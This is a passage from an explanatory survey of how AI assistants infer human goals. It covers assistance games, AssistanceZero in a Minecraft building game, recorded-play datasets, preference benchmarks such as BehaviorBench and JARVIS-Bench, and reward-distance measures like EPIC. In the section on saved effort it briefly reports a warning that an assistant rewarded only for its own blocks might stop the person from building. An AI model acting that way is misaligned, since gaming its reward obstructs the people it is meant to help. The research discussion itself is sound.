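Lee and colleagues acknowledge that each of these teachers may not resemble a real person, and suggest combining several faults in one teacher. The teacher with the 10 percent error rate is especially artificial, because it is as likely to choose wrongly between an excellent clip and a terrible one as between two that are nearly the same.

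## The Minecraft builder: inferring a goal while helping with it

In nearly all the scenarios so far, the learner watches first and acts afterwards, if it acts at all. A kitchen assistant has to watch and act at the same time. It could wait until it's obvious what the person is cooking, but by then there may be nothing left to help with. Instead, it could start on a job that every likely recipe needs, or hold up two pans and see which one the person reaches for.

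An assistance game is a Markov decision process with two players, a person and an assistant, who share one reward function. The reward depends on θ, which stands for whatever the person wants. The person knows θ and the assistant doesn't. In the version that Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) use in *AssistanceZero*, the two players try to make this total as large as possible on average:

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots, \qquad \text{where } r_t = R(s_t, h_t, a_t; \theta)$$

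Here $r_t$ is the shared reward at turn *t*, $s_t$ is the state, $h_t$ and $a_t$ are the actions of the person and the assistant, and γ is the discount rate. The assistant's policy can use everything that has happened so far, but not θ. The assistant gets no reward for inferring θ itself, so inference raises its reward only if it leads to better help.

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) proposed an early version in which the assistant can also choose to do nothing. It treats the person's behaviour as a fixed part of the world. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the person a player too, who can choose actions partly to teach the assistant. On the AXRP podcast, Hadfield-Menell gave the example of a morning routine. A robot that inferred a reward function from the routine and naively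 pursued it would wash its own face and try to drink coffee. In an assistance game, it would make the coffee while the person washed.

The definition assumes that people know what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption and studies a robot helping someone who is still learning what they want.

### Three doors

The early test scenarios were small grids with at most about ten possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. An invented scenario with three goals is enough to show when helping early is better than waiting.

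A person is equally likely to want a lemon, a plum or a gemstone. Each object is behind its own door, four steps away. Opening a door takes four turns, so the person needs eight turns without help. An assistant can open one door per outing by remote control, which also takes four turns. The gemstone is to the west. The lemon and the plum are to the east, and the shortest routes to them separate only at the third step.

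If the assistant starts on the correct door immediately, it saves the person four turns, and each turn of delay reduces the saving by one. After the person takes one step east, guessing between the two fruit doors saves three turns half the time, or 1.5 on average. Waiting for the third step always saves one turn.

| When the assistant picks a door | Average turns saved if a wrong door is harmless | Average turns saved if a wrong door costs the person two turns |
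|---|---|---|
| Before the person moves | 1.33 | 0 |
| After the first step | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| As soon as it is certain | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Guessing which fruit the person wants is better than waiting, as long as opening the wrong door sets the person back by less than one turn. If both fruits were behind the same door, the assistant could open it after the first step and save three turns on every outing, without finding out which fruit the person wanted.

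The person can also make the inference easier. Suppose a second route to the plum takes five steps and starts in a different direction. If everyone who wants a plum takes it, the first step shows which of the three goals the person has, and every outing saves three turns, even counting the extra step. But this works only if the assistant expects it and treats a step east as a sign that the person wants lemons. Someone who wants a plum but takes the shortest route will then find the door closed.

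### Acting to be understood

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a person can sometimes do better by not behaving like an expert. In their example, the person makes two items (paperclips, staples or one of each) while the assistant watches. The assistant then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Two staples are worth 1.02, and one of each is worth 1. But if the person makes two staples, the assistant will make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the assistant will make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the person 0.02 on their own items but gains them 4.1 on the assistant's.

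They also simulated a demonstrator who steers a robot around a grid. An expert goes straight to the most rewarding area and stays there, so the learner finds out little about the rest. A demonstrator who is trying to teach visits other good areas too. Across 500 random reward functions, learners had less regret after the teaching demonstrations, meaning that their behaviour came closer to the best possible. Regret was lowest when the learner expected a moderate amount of error from the demonstrator. If it expected perfection, many reward functions fitted the same path, so the demonstrator could not signal the difference between them.

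Unlike that learner, the robot in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) allows for teaching. A person and the robot take turns adding blocks to a small structure, and the person wants one of two shapes. Two blocks are still missing. Shape A needs both at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

A literal robot assumes that people build as if they were alone. Someone who wants A must place a side block, while someone who wants B could equally well start with either. If *b* is the robot's starting probability for A, a side block changes it to

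$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

With *b* at 0.2, this is only one third, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes B. Starting with a top block instead would make the robot certain that the person wants B. Whenever *b* is below one third, a person who wants A can't get it, however carefully they act.

A pedagogic person chooses actions partly for what they reveal, and a pragmatic robot expects this. Someone who wants B loses nothing by starting with the top block, which nobody building A would place. The pragmatic robot therefore treats a side block as conclusive evidence for A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning produces the best possible joint result if it gives every goal its own signal and signalling has no downside.

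The pragmatic robot does badly with people who aren't signalling. Suppose one person in five wants A, and the robot's starting probability matches this. The table shows how often the robot completes the right shape.

| | Person builds as if alone | Person acts to be understood |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic robot | 60% | 100% |

When people who want B build as if alone, half of them start with the side block, and the pragmatic robot then builds A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that earlier work raised this kind of objection. They answer that the pragmatic robot at least gives people a way to get any shape they want, which is what they mean by corrigible. That is a good reason to use such a robot with people who can practise. In a test, though, the robot could score 60 or 100 percent depending on whether the demonstrator is teaching, so the designer needs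 to report which kind of demonstrator the test uses.

With repetition, a person and an assistant can also learn signals that neither would have guessed. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a game in which the person's preference can change every round and the assistant sees only what the person does. They measure "assistance regret", the gap between the pair's total reward and a fixed fraction of what the best pair of policies would have earned. Their algorithms shrink the average gap towards zero for a fraction of 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 percent. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false.

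The total gap grows at most roughly as the number of rounds to the power 3/4 if the two players start with no shared code, and roughly as the square root if they agree on one in advance. Ignoring constants, these bounds put the average gap per round after 10,000 rounds at 0.1 without the code and 0.01 with it. The guarantees require the person to follow an algorithm too, which real people won't do exactly. Also, because the assistant sees the reward after every round, it can learn by trial and error which response to each action earns the most reward, without inferring what the person wants.

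### Partners who train together

Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, let two neural networks develop their own signals. In each ten-turn game, the networks move around a 5-by-5 grid with ten objects of two kinds. One kind adds 1 to the score and the other subtracts 1, but only the network that stands in for the person has information about which is which.

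In one version, each move by the informed partner carried a penalty of 0.4. The partner scored 1.2 per game when it played alone, and the pair scored 3.6, nearly all of it through the assistant. The pair scored 4.0 when the assistant knew the target from the start. The assistant had learned to draw conclusions even from its partner standing still. In a second version, both could see only the neighbouring squares, and the assistant followed its partner until a move revealed the target. In a third version, with a single object, the assistant in effect asked whether to collect it by moving into its partner's view. The partner then stepped closer only if the object was worth collecting.

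Ten people later took the informed partner's place and collected lemons or plums. They scored 4.2 with the assistant and 3.8 alone, but in 12 percent of games the assistant collected only the wrong fruit. In the remaining games, people did as well with it as its training partner had. The assistant had learned to infer that partner's goal more reliably than a person's. Woodward and colleagues saw the same problem in the version with limited vision. There, a pair tended to make the same first move in every game, but the direction of that move differed between training runs. A test that pairs an assistant only with its training partner would miss this fault.

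### A house the assistant can't see

Laidlaw and colleagues built the Minecraft Building Assistance Game to test assistance games with far more possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each of which is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. Only the person sees the finished house, which appears as a transparent outline. On each turn, each player can move, place a block, break one or do nothing. A correct placement or removal earns 1 point, and an incorrect one loses 1. The target houses come from an earlier project in which people built any house they liked, and the assistant is tested on houses it didn't see in training.

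There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. The problem is easier than it sounds, because people build houses with floors, walls and roofs. An assistant that has seen the training houses can treat almost all other arrangements of blocks as very unlikely from the start.

The assistant trains with a simulated builder, so Laidlaw and colleagues first tried eight builders to find a realistic one. Two learned to build well through reinforcement learning, one with PPO and the other with AlphaZero, and the PPO builder was approximately Boltzmann-rational. Three imitated recordings of five people. The other three used piKL, which starts with the moves an imitator would consider and plans ahead to choose among them. The table shows both reinforcement learning builders, the best imitator and the best piKL builder.

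| Builder | Error in predicting people's actions (lower is better) | Share of the house finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant with each of the eight builders, then tested every assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with the two reward-driven builders did worst, and those trained with planning imitators generally did best.

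### How AssistanceZero works

An assistant can keep a separate probability for each goal when there are three doors, but not when there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so AssistanceZero uses a neural network to estimate what belongs in each cell. It extends AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves.

1. The network takes in the game so far. It suggests moves for the assistant, estimates the future reward, gives a probability for each kind of block in each cell of the finished house, and predicts the person's next action.
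2. The search simulates many possible continuations. For each move by the assistant, it draws a likely action by the person, works out the new state, and estimates the reward by averaging over the houses the network considers possible.
3. The assistant chooses its move according to how often the search tried each one.
4. After a batch of play, training brings the network's suggested moves closer to the search's choices. It also corrects the other three outputs against the rewards, the true house and the builder's actual actions. The cycle then starts again.

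If a block has probability *p* of being right, placing it earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average. An assistant that considers only the immediate reward should therefore place a block as soon as it is more than 50 percent sure the block is right. The search can also account for later effects, such as what the person's next action will reveal about the house.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with assistants trained in other ways. An assistant trained with PPO has to learn to predict the house and to act on its predictions at the same time, from the reward alone. An autocomplete-style assistant was trained on 10,000 simulated games to predict a builder's next action, and it acts only when it is confident. They made a fourth assistant by training this one further on recordings of an expert human helper.

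| Assistant | Simulated builder in the test | Builder's actions alone | Builder's actions with the assistant | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, basic version | Imitation | 200 | 203 | 0% |
| PPO, best version | Imitation | 200 | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | Imitation | 200 | 158 | 27.0% |
| Autocomplete | Imitation with planning | 245 | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitating an expert helper | Imitation with planning | 245 | 241 | 2.9% |
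| AssistanceZero | Imitation with planning | 245 | 179 | 26.0% |

Early in training, most of PPO's blocks are wrong, so it learns to build little or nothing.

Sixteen people then each built one house five times, first for practice, then alone and with three different helpers in varying order. They didn't know which helper they had. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert.

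### What one broken block reveals

Laidlaw and colleagues give three examples of the assistant's behaviour, which demonstrate different amounts of inference. In one, the person outlines a foundation and the assistant digs it out. This takes very little knowledge of the goal, much like opening a door that leads to both fruits. In another, the assistant works out the structure of a roof from the person's first blocks and completes it while the person builds elsewhere.

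The assistant's response to a correction is the best evidence that it infers the goal from what the person does. When the assistant has built the walls too high and the person breaks one of the extra blocks, the assistant breaks the others. General knowledge of houses had led it to the wrong height, so the change must come from what the person did, and the assistant applied it to blocks the person hadn't touched. This also impressed participants in the study. The evidence would be stronger with a measured success rate that included cases where the person breaks a block to make a window and the rest of the wall should stay.

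A version of the assistant whose network had no memory built essentially nothing (−0.6 percent of the house, with a margin of error of about 5 points), even though it could see every block already in place and could still have learned what houses usually look like. This suggests that the full assistant uses what happened earlier in the game and isn't just building an average house, although the version without memory may simply have trained badly.

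### When saved effort misleads

The effort an assistant saves is a natural measure of its success. Fern and colleagues used it for two computer games and for a tool that guesses which folder a computer user is looking for. But a person may also take fewer actions because less work got done. With one of the PPO assistants, the simulated builder took 194 actions instead of 200, and the finished share of the house fell from 70.8 to 68.2 percent. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore look for both fewer actions and an equally complete house.

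Counting the assistant's own contribution has a different flaw. Some PPO versions rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, and the paper warns that this could encourage it to stop the person from building so that it can do the work itself.

Even when an assistant does save a person effort, it may have inferred little about them. Fern and colleagues analyse a simplified game in which unhelpful assistance does no harm. They prove that an assistant that looks only one step ahead falls short of one that knows the goal by no more than the entropy of the goals, a measure of how unpredictable they are. So if nearly everyone wants the same folder, an assistant can ignore the user and still do almost as well as one that knows the goal. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) describes some robotic systems that also help without working out the person's task, by nudging imprecise commands towards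 what an expert would do.

A difference in saved effort may also come from how certain each assistant must be before it acts. The autocomplete assistant received the same evidence about the house as AssistanceZero, but it acted only when it was very confident in its prediction of the builder's next action. It may have inferred more than its 2.3 percent of the house suggests. Researchers can check AssistanceZero's inferences more directly by comparing its predictions for each cell with the hidden house after every action the person takes.

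All these scores also depend on the simulated builder. AssistanceZero saved 21 percent of the imitator's actions and 27 percent of the planning imitator's. Laidlaw and colleagues hope to train chat assistants the same way, with one language model playing the user and another judging whether the assistant completed the user's task. An assistant could then learn the simulated user's habits and still misread real people, as the fruit collector did in 12 percent of its games.

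## Recorded players and daily routines: tests built on real behaviour

An assistant that trains with a simulated partner may learn that partner's quirks, so it makes sense to test learners on records of real people too. In an online discussion about AI alignment, a user called P. described what they considered the simplest acceptable benchmark of this kind. People play a video game for the first time, trying to get as many points as they can, and play it badly. The learner receives a record of what they saw and did, but not their scores. It then plays in their place, still without seeing the score, and the researcher counts its points.

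P. explained only the condition that the play should be bad enough that a learner can't succeed by imitating it, but there are good reasons for the others too. Telling the players to maximise the score gives the researcher a known goal to check the learner's answer against, and a computer can calculate the score exactly. The players must be trying, because a bored player who is seeing how fast they can crash has a different goal. They must be new to the game so that they make plenty of genuine mistakes. A beginner at Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, often misses the ball. A learner that copies the beginner will miss it too, and can do better only by working out that the beginner was trying to hit it.

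A learner with access to the score could ignore the people and learn by trial and error. P. would also prefer to remove the score from the screen, because a learner could read it there. P. wanted everybody to follow the same precise rules, because researchers who had run similar tests chose their own details and used another program as the demonstrator.

P. also outlined a harder version, which they had not yet seen in any paper. The recorded game has two players, who see it from different positions. The second player may be a person or a program, and may help the first player, oppose them or do neither. From the recordings, the researcher trains an imitator that predicts the first player's moves very well. The learner then takes the second player's place and plays alongside the imitator. It gets no recordings and no score, and must earn as many points as possible for the first player.

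This resembles the Minecraft building game, except that the learner starts with no record of how people play. P. thought that good results here would make them much more optimistic about solving alignment. But an imitator is reliable only in situations that resemble its recordings. If a player was recorded only against opponents, the imitator would have to guess how that player would react to help.

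### How close the recordings come

Another user replied that two collections of recorded play, Atari-HEAD and CrowdPlay, seemed to be exactly what P. wanted. Both come close, but Atari-HEAD doesn't meet the condition about bad play.

In *Atari-HEAD*, Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019) recorded four people playing 20 Atari games for 117 hours, along with their eye movements and the points they earned in each frame. *Selective Eye-gaze Augmentation To Enhance Imitation Learning In Atari Games* (2020), which reuses the recordings, calls the players "novices who were familiar with the game environment". But they played much better than novices, because the game paused at every frame until they pressed a key. In Breakout they averaged 440 points in 15 minutes, compared with 32 for people playing at full speed in an earlier study. In 8 of the 20 games, their best scores matched or beat the world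 record, so a perfect copy of such a player would score about as well as a learner that had inferred the goal.

Pausing does help, though, because people take about a quarter of a second to react, so a recording made at full speed pairs each move with the wrong picture. In one Breakout example, the player moved the paddle 17 frames after the picture that required it, and lost a life. Pausing fixes the pairing but also removes many of the mistakes that P. wanted to keep. An older collection, *The Atari Grand Challenge Dataset* (2017), suits P.'s purpose better in this respect, since its players came from the internet and varied widely in skill.

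CrowdPlay has more variety. Farama Foundation's *The CrowdPlay Atari Dataset* describes more than 300 hours of play, including people playing with each other and with AI partners, the kind of material P.'s harder version needs. In some sessions, participants were asked to follow a specific behaviour. These sessions may be the most useful for testing preference inference, because the learner's conclusions can be checked against the instruction. A learner that assumes players want points could do well on ordinary recordings without looking at them, but it would fail when the player was following another instruction.

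*CrowdPlay* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2022) studied how to use incentives and real-time feedback to get high-quality play from online participants. Incentives help ensure that people try, as P. required, but they may also make people play too well.

For the best-known result from these recordings, Zhang and colleagues trained one network to imitate the players' actions and another that also used a model of where the players looked. Using gaze raised game performance by 115 percent. The experiment shows only that gaze improves imitation, but eye movements could also help with inferring preferences, because they carry information about why a person acts and what reward they expect.

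There is less work on inferring rewards from the recordings. The user who replied to P. found two papers that tried versions of inverse reinforcement learning on Atari-HEAD, and listed four others that used trained programs as demonstrators. One of the four, *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (2018), described a method that did well on a simple game called Catcher and scored some points in the racing game Enduro, though fewer than the expert. P.'s test requires a system to outperform its demonstrators, and *Intrinsic Reward Driven Imitation Learning via Generative Model* (2020) reported that most inverse reinforcement learning methods failed to do this in Atari games. These results are too old to show what current systems could do.

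The same user guessed that few people still found learning values from demonstrations interesting, and that researchers had moved on to comparisons, written feedback and language models. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) had already combined demonstrations with people's judgements of which of two clips was better. Without using the game's score, its method beat imitation in seven of nine games and exceeded human performance in two. The comparisons gave the learner information that P.'s test deliberately leaves out, so the result doesn't show what a learner could infer from bad play alone.

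### An assigned goal and a goal of one's own

Video game players are real people with a known goal, but the goal is known only because somebody assigned it. In *Databases of human behaviour and preferences?* (2020), Armstrong asked for data from at least a thousand real people making non-trivial decisions. One reader, Charlie Steiner, objected that a game score is a dull stand-in for what people value, and preferred games with aesthetic choices, such as building a house for the characters in The Sims. Others suggested online auctions, gambling, voting, dating and the films people choose on Netflix.

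These choices express people's own preferences, but the recordings don't include a list of them. A player may give a Sims house a blue sofa because they love blue, because they always pick the first sofa in the menu, or because it was the only one they could afford. The recording is the same in each case. An assistant that later has to furnish a house on a bigger budget needs the right explanation.

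Recent tests for language models get their correct answers in different ways. *PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) returns to simulated people in a test called PICK UP, for which the researchers wrote the answers themselves. *BehaviorBench* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses real trading records and treats what each trader did as the correct answer. *Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JARVIS-Bench, which uses people's diaries and a survey that asked the same people about their preferences.

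| Test | Who is observed | Source of the right answer | Result without the person's history | Best result with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICK UP | 10 simulated users | A list written by the designers | −0.07 points | 1.40 points |
| BehaviorBench, final side of a bet | 2,000 trading accounts | What the account ended up holding | 53.1% | 73.2% |
| BehaviorBench, buy or sell | 2,000 trading accounts | What the account did next | 52.9% | 75.4% |
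| JARVIS-Bench | 42 people | Their survey answers | 35% | 55.0% |

### PICK UP: a written list of likes and dislikes

A simulated user crosses a 5-by-5 grid containing seven coloured shapes, picking some up on the way to an exit. Each user likes one colour and one shape, dislikes one colour and one shape, and is neutral about the rest. Each liked attribute of a collected object adds 1 to the score, and each disliked attribute subtracts 1. If a user likes yellow and dislikes squares, a yellow square adds 0.

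The learner, GPT-4o, reads which objects were available and which ones the user took. With the PREDICT method, it writes a guess at the user's preferences, and a path planner collects objects according to that guess. If the planner's collection differs from the user's, GPT-4o revises the guess, up to three times. It then checks each preference against the user's other examples and drops any preference with too little support.

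In one example, the user likes yellow and circles and dislikes red and squares. They pick up a yellow triangle, a blue circle and a green pentagon. They have no preference for green or pentagons, and take the green pentagon only because it is on their shortest path. GPT-4o doesn't receive the path, so it could reasonably conclude that the user likes green or pentagons. More examples help, because the user will take yellow objects consistently and green ones only when they happen to be on the way.

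PREDICT earned 1.40 points on average, compared with 2.06 for a planner that had the true list of preferences. That is 69 percent of the way from the score with no preferences to the score with the right ones. Behavioural cloning earned −0.01, even after training on 1,000 trajectories from other users. PREDICT's lists were less accurate than its score suggests. Their overlap with the true lists, meaning the number of shared preferences divided by the number that appear on at least one of the two lists, was 0.49. A learner would score about the same by finding only two of a user's four preferences, or by finding three and inventing two.

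A good score on PICK UP is fairly direct evidence that the learner has found the users' preferences, because simulated users have no habits and the learner has to act in new layouts. Only the user's route can obscure those preferences, and the green pentagon shows that even this small constraint can be mistaken for a preference.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also built a writing test, PLUME, in which GPT-4o plays people who each have four preferences, such as using semicolons or writing in the style of a screenplay. On a scale from −2 to 2, a learner that was only given earlier texts to imitate scored 1.07 on summaries, while PREDICT scored 0.78. The two were level on emails, and combining them worked best on both tasks. Imitation compares much better with PREDICT here than on the grid, because an earlier text already shows the style that the next one needs.

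GPT-4o is also a doubtful substitute for a person. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' predictions with three months of records from 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. The models predicted too much activity, were unrealistically polite, and made different users resemble one another. The researchers call the result a "positive average person". A learner that does well with simulated users like this may have trouble with a grumpy or unusual person.

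### BehaviorBench: what traders did next

BehaviorBench uses public records from Polymarket, where people bet on questions such as whether the US Federal Reserve will cut interest rates. They buy and sell YES and NO tokens, and the records identify them only by account. A learner predicts either which side an account will finally hold or whether its next transaction will be a purchase or a sale. The records stop at the end of 2025 because trading then rose sharply, possibly as more automated traders arrived.

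Models predict an account's behaviour better when they see its history. GPT-5.4 got 73.2 percent of final sides right when it read a short profile based on the account's earlier behaviour, and 75.4 percent of purchases and sales right when it read the recent transactions themselves. Replacing an account's profile with an unrelated one made the predictions worse, so the improvement doesn't come just from having more text to read. Labs have since released stronger models than GPT-5.4, but Gemma 3, a small open model with 12 billion parameters, was only two points behind it on final sides.

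Yang and colleagues don't report results for always giving the most common answer or for repeating the account's last action. These simple baselines would make the models' scores easier to interpret, and both might do well on purchases and sales. The researchers removed accounts whose recorded holdings fell below zero, so the remaining accounts had to buy tokens before selling them. They could also keep a token until the bet was settled instead of selling it. If purchases outnumber sales, always answering "buy" could beat the 52.9 percent that a model gets without any history.

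Constraints and habits can predict a trader's next action as well as preferences can. An account that holds no YES tokens can only buy them. Another may always split a large purchase into five small ones, so a fourth purchase is likely after the third. The results on purchases and sales fit such local patterns. Recent transactions led to more accurate predictions than a profile did (75.4 versus 69.1 percent for GPT-5.4), and accuracy was higher for accounts that traded more often within each market.

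The final side of a bet seems to depend on something more stable, since profiles worked better there, but it still isn't obviously a preference. Someone may hold YES on a rate cut without wanting rates to fall, because they expect a cut, think the token was too cheap, or are insuring against losses elsewhere. In the food-truck scenario, observers had to separate what someone wants from what they believe, and here the two remain mixed.

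The paper's measure of "confidence" has a similar problem. It is the share of an account's final holdings on its main side, so someone who owns only a single YES token counts as completely confident. Yang and colleagues state that their labels describe revealed behaviour, not private beliefs. They also note that some actions depend on hidden constraints or plans, which no amount of trading history would reveal. BehaviorBench is a good test of predicting what traders do, but a learner could get the top score without knowing what any of them wants.

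### JARVIS-Bench: diaries and surveys

In JARVIS-Bench, a language model reads a person's diary and has to predict how that person answered questions about their preferences, rather than their next action. The 42 participants kept diaries for 28 to 44 days, recording meals, work, shopping, entertainment, exercise and sleep, often with photographs. They answered 100 multiple-choice questions, each with four options.

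Random guessing gets 25 percent. Models with no information about the person average about 35 percent, presumably because some answers are more common than others. The 54 models average 47 percent when given the whole diary, and the best, GPT-6 Astra, gets 55.0 percent.

GPT-6 Astra reaches 73.2 percent when it also receives a profile of the person and a summary prepared from their survey answers. The summary is deliberately vague and names no question or option, but it comes from the answer key, so the score of 55.0 better measures what the model infers from behaviour.

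Even that figure needs care, because about half of the diary entries are invented. People's own entries were patchy, so Zhang, Huang and colleagues had a language model fill the gaps. It worked from the summary of each person's answers and planted clues to some of them in the invented events, for example as a late dinner or a rearranged errand. The participants confirmed that the results were a plausible picture of their lives. The researchers also tested four models on the real entries alone:

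| Model | No diary | All real entries | 14 days, real and invented | Whole diary, real and invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 34.7% | 38.1% | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 36.0% | 38.6% | 47.3% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.8% | 38.7% | 43.5% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.2% | 30.8% | 43.5% | 32.8% |

In the table, real entries improve the first three models by only 3 to 5 points, and adding the invented ones improves them by another 6 to 11. The amount of text doesn't explain the difference, since 14 days of the mixed diary are more useful than all the real entries together. These results make it hard to accept Zhang, Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the invented entries add to the evidence around real events rather than create the signal. Most of what these models appear to infer from behaviour seems to come from clues that another model wrote with the answers in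 mind. GPT-6 Astra wasn't among the four, so its score on real entries is unknown.

The survey does give JARVIS-Bench one advantage over trading records, because a well-chosen question can distinguish between different reasons for the same behaviour. Someone who has dinner at ten every night may enjoy eating late, be used to it, or work until nine. A learner that mistakes the working hours for a preference for eating late would lose marks on such a question, but would be right every night if tested only on predicting the next dinner time.

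People's answers can also be wrong, as Chan and colleagues warned. Alice might say she prefers healthy food only because she likes to think of herself that way. The wording of a question can also shift her answer, much as the word "sour" lowered bids for chocolate. The survey treats one answer as correct without resolving either problem.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues report no score for a human reader, on the grounds that a stranger can't know a person's preferences better than the person does. That is true, but a human score would help show how much can be inferred from the diaries. If careful readers of the real diaries also got 40 percent, the models' low scores would probably be due to too little evidence rather than poor inference, whereas a human score of 80 percent would mean the models were missing a lot.

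The diaries also contain an answer key that depends less on participants' general opinions of themselves. Participants could mark moments when they would have liked help, and say why. The researchers tested ten models on 254 real events, of which participants had marked 111. The best model, given the events as text, scored 70.5 percent on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Answering "yes" every time would score 60.8 percent, and four of the ten models did worse than that. Even with photographs, no model gave a reason that matched the participant's own for more than 40 percent of the marked events. A model can therefore often detect that somebody wants help without identifying what they want help with.

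## How answers are scored and how much a small scenario can prove

A learner can predict a trader's next move without knowing what the trader wants, so the result of a test depends partly on how the designer scores it. The designer can compare the inferred reward function with the true one, or check how well the learner predicts the demonstrator's next action. The designer can also let the learner act and measure its regret, which is how much true reward it loses compared with the best possible behaviour. This can be done in the setting where the learner watched the demonstrator or in a changed one. The same learner can do very well on one of these four measures and very badly on another.

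### A rocket in a hurry

Armstrong's rocket from *Goal completion* makes a good example if we leave out the lethal accelerations, as he does for part of *goal completion algorithm ideas*. The station is on square 37, each turn carries a penalty of 1, and each acceleration of ±2 carries a true penalty of 10 for discomfort. The pilot flies gently and docks in 13 turns. The earlier bounds imply that any discomfort penalty above 1 would explain this trip.

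Suppose the learner estimates 1.5. It predicts all the pilot's actions correctly. When it flies the rocket itself, it also takes 13 gentle turns, so its regret is zero. Now suppose a trip becomes urgent, and each turn carries a penalty of 5.

| Turns | Hard accelerations needed | Total penalty as the learner calculates it | True total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0 | 65 | 65 |
| 12 | 1 | 61.5 | 70 |
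| 11 | 2 | 58 | 75 |
| 10 | 3 | 54.5 | 80 |
| 9 | 6 | 54 | 105 |

The learner chooses the 9-turn trip. It accelerates by 2 for three turns, coasts for one, accelerates by 1, brakes by 1, then brakes by 2 for three turns. The gentle trip is still the best one, so the learner's regret is 105 − 65 = 40, though nothing in the original setting hinted at this.

But a single changed setting exposes only some errors. The next table gives the regret of four learners that all fit the pilot's original trips perfectly.

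| Learner's penalty for discomfort (true value 10) | Regret when a turn costs 1 | Regret when a turn costs 5 | Regret when a turn costs 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 40 | 18 |
| 3 | 0 | 15 | 18 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The size of an estimate's error is a poor guide to how much harm the error does, because the learner that overestimates the penalty a hundredfold does better than the one that estimates it at 3.

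### Why subtracting one reward function from another fails

If a learner doubles every penalty in the true reward, all its numbers are wrong but it flies every trip correctly. A worse problem, which *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out, is that two reward functions can be almost identical numerically and still rank all behaviour in opposite orders. For example, dividing the rocket's true reward by a million changes no behaviour. Reversing every sign in the result gives a second version that never differs from the first by more than 0.000022, but a learner that uses the reversed version will try to make the trip as long and uncomfortable as possible.

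Shaping also changes the numbers without changing behaviour. Suppose the reward adds 1 point for each square the rocket moves towards the station and takes 1 point back for each square it moves away. Every trip that docks then collects exactly 37 extra points, whatever it does on the way, so the best trip stays the same. In general, shaping adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. Here γ is the discount rate, and Φ gives each state a number (for the rocket, minus its distance from the station).

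Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed a distance that ignores both rescaling and shaping. They call it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It starts by converting each reward function $R$ to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters in the brackets stand for states and actions drawn at random, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. The formula takes the reward for a move, adds the discounted average reward for leaving the new state, and subtracts the average for leaving the old one. The last term corrects for the overall average. Any shaping cancels out. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over some collection of moves, and the distance is

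$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

A distance of 0 means the reward functions are equivalent, and 1 means they are opposites. Two unrelated reward functions are about 0.71 apart.

EPIC can detect a difference that regret in the original setting misses. Gleave and colleagues compare two reward functions on a 3-by-3 grid. Both have the same best route if the agent always moves where it intends. If the agent sometimes slips, one of them favors a detour with a penalty of 1 to stay away from a cliff with a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the two reward functions is 0.27.

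### What the distances miss

EPIC depends on which moves the designer chooses. To show this, Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage for a small maze. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, which is worth more than the real goal. The distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.017 when the moves came from a randomly wandering agent and practically zero when they came from an expert, because neither often went near the spot. The distance rose to 0.397 with a mixture of expert and random moves, which often got around a wall and then strayed from the goal.

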